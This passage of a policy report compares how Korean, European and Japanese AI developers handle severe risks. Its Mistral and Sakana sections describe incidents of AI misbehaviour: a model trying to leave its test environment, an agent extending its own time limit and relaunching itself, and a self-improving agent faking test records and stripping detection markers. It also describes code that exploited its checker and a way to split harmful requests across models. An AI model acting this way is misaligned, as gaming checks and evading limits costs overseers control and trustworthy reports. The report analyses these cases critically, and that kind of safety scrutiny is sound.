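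Naver's treatment of loss of control is the best evidence for a retreat. Naver says that version 2.0 builds on the misuse risks from 2024, but it doesn't mention loss of control, the other half of the old framework, which it had said it took seriously. If staff had concluded that the risk didn't apply to their products, they could have said so in a sentence, but there is no such sentence in the framework or in Song's remarks as Lee reports them. Google DeepMind also revised its policy this year. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* reports that in this update DeepMind combined its sections on misalignment and automated AI research and raised its security standard for misuse risks.

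Both readings are partly right. A change of business explains why Naver added service risks, but not why it removed the risks that come from the model itself. Naver may not have formally abandoned those risks, because the 2024 framework is still on its website and has been edited since March to name the AI Safety Center as its manager. Version 2.0 doesn't make clear whether the old three-month reviews still apply.

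### LG's taxonomy and reviews

LG AI Research bases its approach to AI risk on human rights. The *LG Accountability Report on AI Ethics 2025* (2026) sets out a risk taxonomy called the Korea-Augmented Universal Taxonomy (K-AUT). The taxonomy classifies risks but sets no thresholds, although LG presents it as part of an "AI Safety Framework". LG started from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the international human rights covenants and UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI. It then added Korean law and history because it thinks international standards can miss what matters in non-Western societies.

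| Domain | Risks | Main sources | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal human values | 55 | Human rights declarations and covenants | Incitement to violence, privacy violations, biological weapons |
| Social safety | 75 | Academic studies, international guidelines, national laws | Disinformation, fraud, nuclear weapons, attacks on infrastructure |
| Korean sensitivity | 60 | Korean constitution and statutes, historical scholarship | Distortion of history, relations with North Korea, regional prejudice |
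| Future risk | 36 | Studies of future risks and technologies | Loss of AI control, self-replication, technology monopolies |

The full list contains most of the severe risks that concern frontier-safety researchers. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons have an entry, as do malicious software and attacks on power grids. LG gives loss of AI control as a leading example of a future risk. The closest detailed entries are five "AI agent risks": agents that collude, evade human oversight, make serious errors without a human check, exceed their authority or copy themselves. They make up about 2% of the taxonomy. (One of the other entries, on political bias, appears twice with the same description, so there are really 225 risks.)

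The entries on AI agents in LG's taxonomy can't have come from human rights declarations. Another entry uses vocabulary from the AI-safety field, warning against developing artificial general intelligence without alignment research or attention to existential risk. LG credits unnamed international organisations and leading institutions for this part of the list, so it is unclear how the ideas reached the company. The rest of the taxonomy has a separate, well-documented origin, and is better evidence than anything in Naver's documents that a company can arrive at some of the same risks, including weapons, from a tradition older than effective altruism.

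LG uses the taxonomy to judge its models' responses. Each risk has five criteria, and a response that breaks any one of them counts as inappropriate. This works well for hate speech, where the harm is in the words, but poorly for self-replication, because a model can answer a question about copying itself without breaking any criterion and still be able to do it. A dangerous-capability evaluation would test that ability by giving the model a controlled computer system and measuring how much of the process it could complete.

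The weapons entries have a similar problem. A refusal doesn't show whether the model has knowledge that could help an attacker. This matters more for LG than for a company that keeps its models private, because LG releases its main models as open weights. Anyone who downloads one can retrain it to stop refusing without removing that knowledge.

LG turned the taxonomy into a benchmark of 2,260 test items, ten for each risk, so the five agent risks are covered by 50 items. LG reports that its K-EXAONE model scored 96.1%, on a test and marking scheme that LG designed itself. Its staff and outside specialists also red-teamed its models in six languages and found kinds of risk that the taxonomy had missed. LG added these to the taxonomy and used the results to retrain its models, which is a sensible way to improve their answers.

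LG's AI Safety Task Force, launched in 2025, runs much of this work. Its members come from ethics, policy, model research, guardrail development and service planning. They develop the taxonomy and work on the safety of the EXAONE models and the ChatEXAONE service. A committee of executives makes the final decisions on ethical questions. LG doesn't say how many people the task force has, whether they work on it full-time or whether they can delay a release.

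Since 2024, LG has put its projects through an "AI Ethical Impact Assessment" that is separate from the taxonomy. A project team describes its work, identifies possible harms, proposes remedies, assigns them to named people with deadlines and later checks whether they did the work. A project can't move to its next stage until the team has completed the assessment. In 2025, LG assessed about 60 projects and found 219 potential risks.

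Data problems made up 60% of those risks. The most common were unrepresentative data, copyright and poorly prepared datasets. Another 18% concerned whole systems, mostly confusion over who was responsible for what. Models accounted for 13%, mainly because of open-source licences and decisions that were hard to explain, and about 9% concerned users and other affected people. LG says teams had carried out 82% of the planned remedies by the time their projects ended. The process seems to be good at catching these problems, but they are ordinary engineering and legal ones, and none of the leading categories concerns weapons, cyberattacks or control.

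The focus of the reviews may reflect the projects. Many of LG's models serve medicine, materials science and manufacturing, where bad data is a more pressing worry than a system that resists being switched off. But a review that starts from each team's own description of its project is unlikely to reveal an ability that nobody on the team expected. Employees in LG's focus groups instead asked whether the company's standards went further than the law required, and wanted rules that were easier to apply.

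The research that LG lists under "responsible AI" is similarly practical. Its six projects cover:

- video models that describe actions or scenes that aren't there
- models that answer questions about a picture from habit instead of looking at it
- detection of AI-generated images
- models that mistake text they should be working on for an instruction
- AI graders that give wrong answers higher marks when the answers include persuasive language
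- whether models that reason step by step express their confidence more accurately

The work on AI graders comes closest to frontier safety. Some plans for controlling powerful systems rely on one model to check another, and a checker that responds to flattery would be unreliable. LG's researchers treat this as a problem of fairness in education, recruitment and model evaluation, and don't test whether a model would deliberately manipulate its grader. None of the six projects examines deception, escape from oversight or help with weapons.

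People at LG know about severe AI risks and have written several of them down, but the company hasn't reported measuring whether its models have the relevant abilities. Its staff seminars in autumn 2025 included a session on how the world is responding to frontier AI risk and another on threats from AI agents. LG AI Research's summary of the year, *Proving Safety, Ensuring Trust*, presents the taxonomy as a guide that helps researchers and developers make ethical judgements in their daily work.

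### KT and other Korean developers

In its *Responsible AI Technical Report* (2025), the telecoms company KT says it studied OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which deals separately with catastrophic risks such as biochemical weapons and cyberweapons. It concluded from the framework that a list of risks should consider how severe each one could be. KT's own list has 11 categories. One of them, "weaponization", combines firearms, cyberattacks, sabotage of infrastructure and weapons of mass destruction.

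KT changed OpenAI's idea considerably. It groups weapons with privacy, copyright and illegal or unethical behaviour as legal matters, and has no category for loss of control. Its evaluators rate each response for harm on a scale from 0 to 3 and report the proportion that score 0. As at LG, a good score means the model answered acceptably. KT has also released a filter that blocks harmful responses. It tests for social bias with KoBBQ, a dataset from Naver's researchers, so Korean companies are evidently sharing tools for content safety. KT's report shows that a company can cite a frontier-safety framework in detail and use it mainly to improve a content filter.

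SK Telecom, Kakao, Upstage and Samsung also build AI models in Korea. This report does not determine what severe-risk policies they have, so it does not score them. Samsung is the most important omission because it signed the Seoul commitments alongside Naver.

### How Naver and LG score

Naver has two columns because its frameworks differ so much. "Partial" means that a company has some of the substance of a marker but an outsider couldn't check it, or that the company covers severe risk only in part.

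| Marker | Naver, 2024 | Naver, 2026 | LG AI Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework with thresholds | Partial: names severe risks and a review schedule, but no danger level | Thin: levels of service impact | Thin: a detailed taxonomy with no trigger |
| Reported dangerous-capability evaluations | None | None | None: scores for responses only |
| Published frontier-safety research | Thin: datasets on bias and sensitive questions | Thin: no new line of work described | Thin: mostly reliability and fairness |
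| Dedicated staff | Thin: a centre with a broad remit | Partial: a permanent safety centre with a broad remit | Partial: a task force with a broad remit |
| Outside testing before release | Thin: a public red-teaming event | Thin: advice from outside experts | Partial: outside red-teamers, but no names or separate findings |
| Stated condition for withholding a model | Partial: a "do not deploy" cell with no test behind it | None | None: projects must complete a review, whatever it finds |

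Some of these scores are debatable. One could rate Naver's "do not deploy" cell as thick, since few companies had put those words in a policy by June 2024. But outsiders couldn't tell which models belonged in the cell, and Naver could always keep a model out of it by classing the model as general-purpose. LG's outside red-teaming might also deserve a higher score if the company named the testers and said whether they finished before each release.

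Naver's 2024 framework is weak evidence against the strongest version of the EA explanation. Naver has no known tie to the movement, yet it included loss of control and biochemical weapons in a corporate policy within weeks of the Seoul summit. The evidence is weak because the practice was partial and the backgrounds of the people who wrote the framework are unknown. The empty row for dangerous-capability evaluations matters more, because such tests need specialists, time and a willingness to publish awkward results. Naver now promises regular progress reports on AI safety. A report with test results for a named model on weapons or autonomy would be stronger evidence than either framework.

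## Company documents from Europe: Mistral, Aleph Alpha and others

Mistral promised in May 2024 to publish a framework for severe risks, but no such document was publicly known by the end of October 2026. The company publishes content filters, usage rules and model specifications. It also let government bodies and security firms test its latest flagship model, Mistral Large 4, before releasing the weights. Aleph Alpha shifted away from competing to build large models in 2024, and its best-known safety-related research helps users see where a model's answer came from.

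### The framework Mistral promised

The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists Mistral among the first sixteen signatories, which had until the next AI summit to publish their frameworks. France hosted that summit in February 2025 in Paris, where Mistral is based. Mistral missed the deadline.

Ten months later, Mistral was still missing from METR's list of published policies. Its blog index lists about 80 posts from September 2023 to 24 August 2026. Judging by their titles, two announce safety tools, both for content moderation, and none announces a safety framework. Press coverage of Large 4 in October doesn't mention one either.

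Mistral may still have a safety framework that it hasn't announced. According to the cybersecurity site Red Hot Cyber, the company has an "AI Governance Hub" with technical documentation for its 2025 flagship and material on governance and risk, which could include a framework. Mistral may also have written one for regulators, because the EU Code of Practice has a chapter on severe risks for providers of the most advanced models. A framework that only regulators can read might satisfy the law, but it wouldn't keep the promise made in Seoul to publish one.

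By signing the Seoul commitments, Mistral also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below thresholds that each company was supposed to set in its own framework. Without them, nobody outside Mistral can tell how much help a model would have to give with a cyberattack or a pathogen before the company withheld it.

### Filters, usage rules and contracts

Mistral's newest safety tool is Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that checks text and images. A business using it writes its own policy in plain language, whereas many filters come with fixed categories. Mistral's examples include checking whether an image is safe to show to a minor and whether an assistant refused a request. Shieldstral runs on a single graphics card, so a small company could afford to use it.

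A customer could write a policy about nerve agents and have Shieldstral block any answer that breaks it, which would be a useful safeguard for a company with a public chatbot. But Shieldstral, like LG's benchmark, assesses a model's answers rather than its knowledge, and someone who downloads a Mistral model to do harm won't install the filter.

Mistral's work on child safety is also content safety. Mistral AI's *Child abuse prevention* commits the company to developing, deploying and maintaining its models in ways that prevent child sexual abuse. Mistral made the commitment with Thorn, a nonprofit that builds child-protection technology. When Euronews (2025) asked about the partnership, a Thorn spokesperson said the two weren't working together on red-teaming at the time but were in discussions. Euronews was reporting on an outside test of two released Mistral models. The test also found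 that they were much more likely than rival models to give out dangerous weapons information.

Mistral's usage policy, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, forbids users to compromise anyone's security, create malware or try to get round safety filters. The policy gives Mistral grounds to close the account of a customer who uses its servers, but it has much less force against someone running a downloaded model on their own computer. Unlike a safety framework, it places duties on users rather than on Mistral.

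Mistral AI's *Partner-served deployment terms* come closer to a frontier-safety measure. Some customers receive confidential model weights under these terms. They must guard the weights at least as strictly as their own secrets of similar sensitivity, and must tell Mistral immediately if the weights leak. Frontier-safety frameworks also call for protecting weights, but they base the level of protection on the damage a thief could do with the model, whereas Mistral bases it on how well the customer protects its own information. Mistral's purpose is probably to protect a product.

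### Documents released with Large 3 and Medium 3.5

Mistral released its 2025 flagship, Large 3, that December. The launch post, *Mistral 3*, gives benchmark results and explains how the company worked with Nvidia to make the models run efficiently. In a model card for Large 3, *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512*, Nvidia lists the training and testing data as "Undisclosed" and tells businesses they need to do their own additional testing before deployment.

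Medium 3.5 followed in April 2026. ConductAtlas' *Mistral Medium 3.5 model card* summarises Mistral's document as covering the model's capabilities, access and pricing. No dangerous-capability results have turned up for either model, though Mistral's governance hub could contain some.

Mistral also keeps its training data secret. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* gave the company zero for disclosing how it acquires data, and quoted its statement that "We do not communicate on our training datasets." This secrecy matters for severe risk because a developer can leave dangerous material, such as detailed virology protocols, out of the training data. That safeguard partly survives open release, since a downloader would have to find the missing material and teach it to the model. Mistral may filter its data this way, but outsiders can't check.

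### Outside testing of Large 4

Mistral opened a public preview of Large 4 on 6 October 2026 and released the weights on 29 October. In between, cybersecurity firms, vetted partners and state bodies red-teamed a version with limited moderation and extended cyber abilities, according to Computertrends' *Mistral uvádí Large 4, svůj zatím nejvýkonnější model s otevřenými váhami*. Testing that version was sensible for an open-weight model. Anyone who downloads Large 4 can retrain it to stop refusing, as with LG's open models, so the less restricted version is closer to what an attacker would have.

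Neither Naver nor LG has described outside testing for severe risk as serious as this. But the testers' findings don't seem to be public, and only some of the testers are known. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* describes the security company Orange Cyberdefense as a partner with access to a specialised version. Mistral also says that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is testing open and closed models to understand their cyber abilities. That statement doesn't make clear whether ENISA examined Large 4 before its release.

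It is also unclear whether a bad result could have stopped the release. At the preview, before the testers had finished, Mistral promised to publish the weights by the end of the month. The company could presumably have broken that promise if the testers had found something alarming, but it hadn't said what would count. CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users* reports that Mistral described the released version as an upgrade whose performance the testing had helped to improve. At least some of the testing was therefore ordinary product development with likely customers.

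The model was also changing while people tested it. ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* (the model's nickname) quotes Mistral as saying that a run of reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for successful attempts, was "still in flight" at the preview. Mistral expected the model to improve rapidly over the following weeks. Testers may have missed abilities it gained late in October unless they also tested the final version.

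### Cyber scores and an attempted escape

Mistral has published more about Large 4's cyber abilities than about any other severe risk. It says the model solved 93% of Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from security competitions. *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, from Tom's Hardware, describes three further tests run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. In one, a model must reproduce a real software vulnerability and then fix it. Large 4 scored 82% on that test, the highest of any model, but only 51% and 16% on the other two.

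Large 4's record score is less impressive than it looks. It ranked first partly because it attempted the tasks, whereas OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 declined them and so scored about zero. An open model from the Chinese company Xiaomi scored 79% on the same test.

Still, these results show how a named model performs on skills that an attacker could use, which is about half of a dangerous-capability evaluation. In a full evaluation, the company would also say which score is dangerous and what it does when a model reaches it. Mistral instead presented the scores as a reason to buy the model. Cybernews' *Mistral Le Chonk AI model tests Europe’s AI ambitions* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have restricted access to their most cyber-capable systems.

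According to news.at, Mistral admits that Large 4 could make real attacks easier and says it adjusted the safeguards accordingly. The company reports that the model refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, which it calls the highest rate measured for an open model. If each malicious request had an independent 3.4% chance of being answered, a person who made 20 would have about an even chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts aren't independent, though, and a determined attacker would rephrase failed requests or retrain the model.

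There is less information about loss of control. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice-president of science, told Reuters that the model had tried to go beyond its testing environment. He said that this was expected and that the company had been able to prevent it. Mistral deserves credit for disclosing this. But in the remarks Cybernews reports, Stock doesn't say what task the model was doing, how often it tried to get out or what stopped it. Outsiders would need those details to tell whether the model had followed a badly configured link or had searched for a way round a barrier, which would be much more worrying.

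### What open weights rule out

Once the weights are public, Mistral can't recall the model, see what people do with it or close an abuser's account. It can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. Stock accepts much of this. "It's impossible to contain access," he told reporters on the day of the release. The licence requires anyone offering Large 4 as a service to have a commercial agreement with Mistral, which protects the company's revenue but won't deter a criminal.

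A company that sells access to a model through its own servers can release it cautiously, watch for abuse and tighten the rules. Mistral has to find the serious problems before it publishes a model's weights, so a written condition for withholding a model would be more useful at Mistral than at a closed developer.

Mistral's case for openness rests largely on cyber defence. Defending software often begins with proving that a flaw is real, and a closed model may refuse to help with this. A security team could also lose access to a provider's model during an attack. Attackers get round the safeguards of closed models, so Mistral argues that defenders need equally capable tools that won't refuse them. Stock also says he isn't comfortable living in a world without open weights.

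The closed models' near-zero scores support the point about refusals, because the task they declined ended with fixing the flaw. Recent events, recounted in La Gazette France's *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA*, support the point about access. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its Mythos model, and Anthropic took it offline until the government lifted the ban at the end of the month. A European security team that depended on Mythos would have lost access because of a decision in Washington.

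The objection to public weights is that attackers can download them too. Attackers need only one unpatched system, while a hospital with old equipment may take months to patch all of its own. Defenders also don't need public weights to avoid being cut off from the model. Mistral's confidential-weights contracts already allow a customer to run a private copy, and the company gives selected partners a specialised version of Large 4. If Mistral vetted more defenders and gave them private copies, they would have nearly everything it says they need without the public having the model. Small organisations and independent researchers would be worse off, because they might never get through the vetting.

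A better defence for Mistral is that other capable models were already available. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which anyone can download, scored 56 on Artificial Analysis's overall cyber index, compared with 50 for the Large 4 preview. An attacker probably gained little from Large 4 that MiMo-V2.6-Pro didn't already offer. But this argument only works while Mistral is behind, and the company says Large 4 is "showing no signs of saturation". If Mistral expects to catch up, it needs to decide in advance what it will do when its model is the most dangerous one available.

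Mistral has also used openness to explain its poor safety ratings. When it came last of nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's July index, it told the news agency AFP that the index's method suited closed models and penalised open-weight ones, whose users decide how to deploy them and can build the controls they need. It also said that it complies with the EU's AI Act. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai (Zhipu) also release many open-weight models, and all three ranked higher. Openness may explain why Mistral has no plan for monitoring users, but it doesn't prevent the company from publishing thresholds or test results. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said Mistral hadn't answered its questionnaire, though the institute had approached the company many times.

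### Arthur Mensch on slowing down

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the industry to slow improvements in frontier AI when safeguards can't keep pace. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him (Sharma, 2026, *From AI race to AI brakes*). Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, disagreed. He replied "Don't pace" to Amodei, according to TecnoAndroid's *Mistral, Mensch respinge l’appello a rallentare di Amodei*.

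Later that month, Mensch told CNBC that the American debate over AI safety had been a cover for his rivals' "negligence" and that Mistral would not slow down (Constantin 2026, *'A cover for the negligence'*). He has also dismissed American executives' warnings of an existential threat as self-serving.

Mensch has a point about the current leaders' interests, since they would stay ahead if every company slowed down together. But he has an interest in avoiding a slowdown. Mistral had just raised €3 billion to catch up, and slowing down would hurt it more than it would hurt Anthropic. Neither man's incentives show whether the danger is real.

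Mensch accused OpenAI, Anthropic and others of negligence after a series of cyber incidents involving their models, and he may well be right. If so, a developer's poor controls can cause severe harm, and Mistral needs good ones, since its own model has already tried to leave a test environment. Calling other companies negligent also implies that Mistral knows what reasonable care would be. It could write that standard down without agreeing to slow down.

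Mensch's rejection of a slowdown doesn't explain why Mistral has no safety framework, since companies such as Meta and xAI have published frameworks while competing hard. Judging by his remarks, Mistral's leaders are unlikely to adopt frontier-safety practices just because Anthropic recommends them. They may be more willing to adopt them as security testing, which their customers want anyway.

### Aleph Alpha

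Aleph Alpha began in 2019 as one of Germany's main hopes for a home-grown competitor to OpenAI. It trained the Luminous family of language models, and in 2023 large German companies backed it, including Bosch and the Schwarz Group, owner of the supermarket chain Lidl. In 2024 it changed direction. Its co-founder Jonas Andrulis said having a European language model was not enough of a business in itself, and the company promoted PhariaAI, software that helps businesses and public authorities run and control AI systems.

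Its shareholders may have changed since then, and its current ownership is unconfirmed. The 2023 investors were mostly industrial companies with an obvious commercial interest, so their investment is not evidence of a tie to EA.

Aleph Alpha's change of direction made some frontier-safety work less relevant. A company that helps a ministry use existing models has less reason to test for dangerous abilities than one that trains the largest models. It may still need to restrict what an AI agent can do on a government network, which is a control problem on a smaller scale. Aleph Alpha is not among the Seoul signatories in METR's index or on METR's December 2025 list of companies with frontier-safety policies.

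Aleph Alpha's explainability research is the part of its work that most plausibly counts as frontier safety. In 2023 its researchers and academic partners presented AtMan, a method for finding which parts of an input led to a model's answer. For example, a clerk might give the model a document saying that a permit is valid for two years and ask how long the permit lasts. AtMan reduces the attention the model pays to each word in turn and measures how much less likely the answer "two years" becomes. If weakening the word "two" causes the biggest drop, AtMan highlights that word. AtMan only needs to run the model forwards, so it uses less memory than methods that also calculate backwards through the whole network.

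AtMan's highlighting could keep a clerk from trusting an invented answer, or help a safety researcher find the phrase in a prompt that made a model ignore its instructions. But it explains one answer at a time by reference to the input, so it is unlikely to reveal whether a model has learned to behave differently when its input suggests nobody is checking. Anthropic's interpretability researchers try to identify concepts and processes inside the model, which is closer to what a test for deception would need.

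AtMan is useful transparency research but not frontier-safety research. It would count as frontier safety if Aleph Alpha used it to study deception or dangerous knowledge in a capable model, because the distinction depends on how researchers use a method.

Black Forest Labs, another well-known German developer, makes image models. The main risks of these models, such as fake photographs of real people, fall under content safety, so the company adds little to this comparison.

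### How Mistral and Aleph Alpha score

As with EA ties, "unknown" is a weaker claim than "none found".

| Marker | Mistral | Aleph Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Framework with thresholds | None found, despite the promise made in Seoul | None on METR's list of December 2025 |
| Reported dangerous-capability evaluations | Partial: cyber scores for Large 4, with no danger level | Unknown |
| Published frontier-safety research | Thin: a content classifier | Thin: explanations of individual answers |
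| Dedicated staff | Unknown | Unknown |
| Outside testing before release | Partial: governments and security firms tested Large 4, but no findings are public | Unknown |
| Stated condition for withholding a model | Thin: a general promise in Seoul, with no threshold of its own | Unknown |

Mistral's score for outside testing is the most debatable. Artificial Analysis independently tested the model and published its cyber results before the weights came out, which on a generous reading is thick practice. But the firm was comparing products, and its results are weak evidence of whether Large 4 was safe to release. The people who examined the less restricted version would know more about its safety.

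Naver wrote down severe risks in 2024 but reported no tests for them, while Mistral arranged tests in 2026 without a public list of the risks that would stop a release. Neither company has known ties to EA. Mistral's tests accompanied a model with cyber abilities close to those of the leading open models, and cybersecurity customers were a main market for it. That timing fits the capability explanation, but a company selling a security product would have good reason to invite security experts to try it anyway.

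## Company documents and incidents from Japan: Sakana AI and others

Of the five main developers, Sakana AI has written most openly about its own systems misbehaving. Since June 2026 it has also run a laboratory for AI that improves itself, which is some of the riskier research. But it has no known rule for when it would stop an experiment or withhold a model. Japan's larger technology companies have filed reports on AI risk with the OECD, but what they wrote there about weapons or loss of control is unknown.

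### What Sakana builds

Most of Sakana AI's products depend on models that other companies trained. Its early research merged existing models into new ones. Its Namazu models start from foreign open-weight models, which Sakana trains further on Japanese language and business customs. Sakana says this training also makes the models' answers more neutral, which is a form of content safety.

Fugu, which Sakana launched in June 2026, coordinates several companies' models. A customer sends a request to one address, and Fugu assigns parts of it to different models. NDTV's *A Japanese AI System Reportedly Beat Claude 5 On Certain Benchmarks* reports Sakana's own scores. The stronger version, Fugu Ultra, got 95.5% on a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, against 94.6% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The gap is about two questions, so it is safer to treat the two systems as level.

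Testing each model separately doesn't show what they can do together. Anthropic may check whether its model will help with an attack, but a coordinator can divide the attack among several models so that each receives a piece that looks harmless. It could also pass a request that one model refused to another that is less likely to refuse. It is unknown whether Fugu does either of these things, or whether Sakana has tested for them.

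In July Sakana released Fugu-Cyber, a version for security work, and advertised its scores on cybersecurity benchmarks. In the announcement, Sakana AI complained of "a lot of fearmongering" about what frontier models can do in cybersecurity. It mainly objected to the idea that buying access to a strong model solves an organisation's security problems, arguing that people still have to validate the results. That is good advice for a bank's security team, but it is less reassuring about attackers, who can tolerate many false leads if one of them works.

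Sakana announced on 26 October 2026 that it plans to train its own model from scratch, provisionally called Sawara, according to the Japanese news aggregator HeadTopics (*Sakana AIが独自大規模言語モデル開発へ「Sawara」事前学習開始*). Training of a small version was due to start in December, and Sakana hopes to publish its weights in spring 2027. A larger version would have several hundred billion parameters or more. Until now, Sakana could leave much of the testing for dangerous abilities to the companies whose models it used, but with Sawara it has no earlier developer to rely on.

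### The AI Scientist and its time limit

Sakana's best-known research agent, The AI Scientist, produces machine-learning papers with almost no human help. Sakana built the first version in 2024 with researchers at Oxford and the University of British Columbia. Someone gives the system working code on a topic, and it proposes ideas, searches a database of papers to check whether they are new, rewrites the code to test them, runs the experiments and writes up the results. A second program reviews the paper. Each paper cost about $15.

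Sakana AI listed the system's odd behaviors under the heading "bloopers". In one run, the system added an instruction for the script to launch itself, so each new copy launched another without end. In another, its experiments exceeded the time limit, and it tried to extend the limit instead of making the code faster. Sakana described this as the system modifying its own execution script. Some readers saw it as an early case of an AI system acquiring resources and escaping human control, which safety researchers had long predicted.

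Sakana's released code suggests a more ordinary explanation. The AI Scientist works with two files. One contains the experiment, and the other runs it from outside and, in the released version, also enforces the time limit. Judging by the screenshots Sakana published, the system changed timing code in the experiment file, which it had been asked to keep rewriting. The released instructions include no rule against changing the time limit.

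The self-launching script has a similar explanation. The instructions mention the command that will run the experiment after each change, but they don't make clear that a separate program will execute that command. The system may have treated starting the next run as part of its task. Some doubt remains about both incidents, because the screenshots don't match the released logs, and the time-limit edit seems to come from an earlier version of the code that outsiders haven't seen.

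So the AI Scientist probably didn't break out of anything. The time limit case still shows that a limit is useless if the system can edit the file that sets it. Sakana recommended sandboxing, or running the system in a closed environment where its mistakes can't reach other computers. A sandbox would confine a script that keeps copying itself, but it wouldn't stop the system from changing the rules of its own experiment inside the sandbox. Preventing that requires keeping the timer and the scoring where the system can't change them.

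Sakana also discussed much worse possibilities in the same announcement. If someone asked such a system to find interesting biological materials and connected it to a laboratory run by robots, it could make a dangerous virus or poison before its overseers noticed. A system asked for interesting software could write a computer virus. Sakana concluded that researchers needed to "immediately prioritize" learning how to align these systems with human values. The announcement came about two months after Naver published its first framework, and Sakana's example is more specific than anything in Naver's text. But Sakana didn't measure how close The AI Scientist was to being able to do either.

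### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The misbehaviour in Sakana's 2025 work is harder to blame on unclear instructions. The Darwin Gödel Machine, another project with the University of British Columbia, is a program that writes software and rewrites its own code. It starts with one coding agent, which proposes a change to itself. The researchers' system tests the altered version on programming problems and adds working versions to an archive, which later versions are built from. The changes affect the program around the language model, such as its tools for editing files, but not the model itself. Sakana AI's *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence* reports that the score on SWE-bench, a set of real software-repair tasks, rose by 30 percentage points, more than doubling.

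Some versions falsely claimed to have run tests and produced fake records of the results. The researchers then tried to get the system to correct this itself. They scored each version on how rarely it fabricated tool use, which the scoring program detected using markers in the agent's records. One version removed the markers and got a perfect score without solving the problem.

This can happen without any intent to deceive. The method makes many variations and keeps those that score well, so if disabling the detector raises the score, a version that disables it will tend to survive. That makes the result more worrying in one respect, because the same thing could happen in any self-improving system whose changes can affect its own assessment, however harmless the goal its designers gave it.

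The researchers ran the agents in sandboxes with time limits, restricted their web access and had people monitor the process. The archive also recorded each version's ancestry, so the researchers could trace the removal of the markers to a particular change. These precautions are sensible for an experiment with a few coding agents, but reading every change would be much harder if the system made thousands a day or wrote code that few people understood.

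Sakana had already faced a similar embarrassment. Early in 2025 it presented a system that writes faster code for graphics chips, then had to correct its claims because some of the code had exploited gaps in the program that checked it. Sakana's blog index includes an interview in which the chief executive discusses the error and AI cheating, and a later report on building a more robust benchmark. The error put nobody in danger, but Sakana's checks had failed to catch the cheating before it published the results.

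### The Recursive Self-Improvement Lab

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system improves the way AI systems are built, and the improved system then makes the next round of improvements. The Darwin Gödel Machine does a limited version of this, because its underlying language model doesn't improve. In the full version, AI agents would redesign and retrain the model itself with little human help, and progress could become very fast. heise online's *AIs that program themselves*, a report on the lab's launch, presents Sakana's plans alongside a warning from Anthropic that people could lose control if AI advanced faster than institutions could respond.

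Sakana's plan has four steps: build models designed for agents, use them to automate research, have the agents write and verify the code of their own underlying models, and make the method available to countries and institutions that can't afford the largest computing clusters. Sakana argues that Japan's smaller supply of computing power will force it to find efficient methods. The Decoder calls this a plausible research direction but notes that nobody has shown that self-improvement can make up for a shortage of computing power.

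The lab's safety statement is two short paragraphs near the end of its launch announcement. Sakana says it has met three kinds of failure in its own work:

- Evolutionary loops "drift off-distribution". A system that keeps selecting whatever scores best can wander into situations where its tests no longer measure anything useful.
- Self-modifications pass benchmarks and then fail in real use.
- Agents find shortcuts around the constraints that people gave them.

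The list is short but honest, and the incidents of 2024 and 2025 support it. The agent's removal of the markers from its records and the graphics-chip code are both examples of shortcuts. Of the three failures listed, shortcuts are the closest to what frontier-safety researchers call loss of control. The other two mainly concern whether the system works. The statement doesn't mention weapons or cyberattacks, although Sakana had raised the danger of viruses and poisons two years earlier.

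Sakana promises to publish openly, including negative results, and to build "verifiable safeguards" into its self-improvement loops from the start. Its record makes the promise of openness fairly credible. Outsiders could correct the story of the AI Scientist's time limit only because Sakana had released the code. But if the lab succeeds, publishing its methods in full would also let others run them without its safeguards.

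It is less clear what would make a safeguard verifiable. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the original Gödel machine, which would change its own code only after proving mathematically that the change was an improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses tests instead because such proofs are impractical for real software. "Verifiable" might therefore mean a proof about some small part of the system, a record that staff can inspect, or a check by someone outside the company. An outside check would be the most convincing, but Sakana doesn't name anyone who would do it.

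The announcement also gives no level of ability at which the lab would add protections, and no result that would make it stop. Sakana says that responsible self-improvement "is not a constraint on capability" but what makes capability sustainable. That is often true, since a system that cheats on its tests is a bad product, but a stopping rule is for cases where the system works very well and its developers can no longer tell whether it is safe. The lab's job advertisement says its staff work directly with David Ha, the chief executive. He could stop a project quickly but also has the most to lose from stopping it.

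In October Sakana announced a self-improvement method called Multi-Agent Self-Supervision. A single model solves tasks as a team of virtual agents, proposes better ways to organise the team, judges which work best, and then trains on the winning team's output. The company and its collaborators at Berkeley ran two rounds with an open-weight model of 27 billion parameters. The model's efficiency, measured as its score per unit of text produced, rose to 1.2 to 1.6 times its earlier level on four research benchmarks. Two rounds can't show whether the gain would continue.

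Sakana's comment on this work is more pointed than its statement at the lab's launch. It warns that a model judging its own research may have the same blind spots in both roles, so it could mistake an error for progress and then learn from it. Sakana says people need to understand such failures and keep effective ways to detect them and intervene. It describes the problem clearly, but doesn't say in the announcement who would intervene or on what evidence.

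The model's small size also matters because laws and company policies often use training compute to decide which models need extra checks. Sakana says it aims to get frontier results with less compute. If it succeeds, its most worrying systems could fall below thresholds that regulators designed for much larger ones. In that case, a rule based on what a system can do would be more useful.

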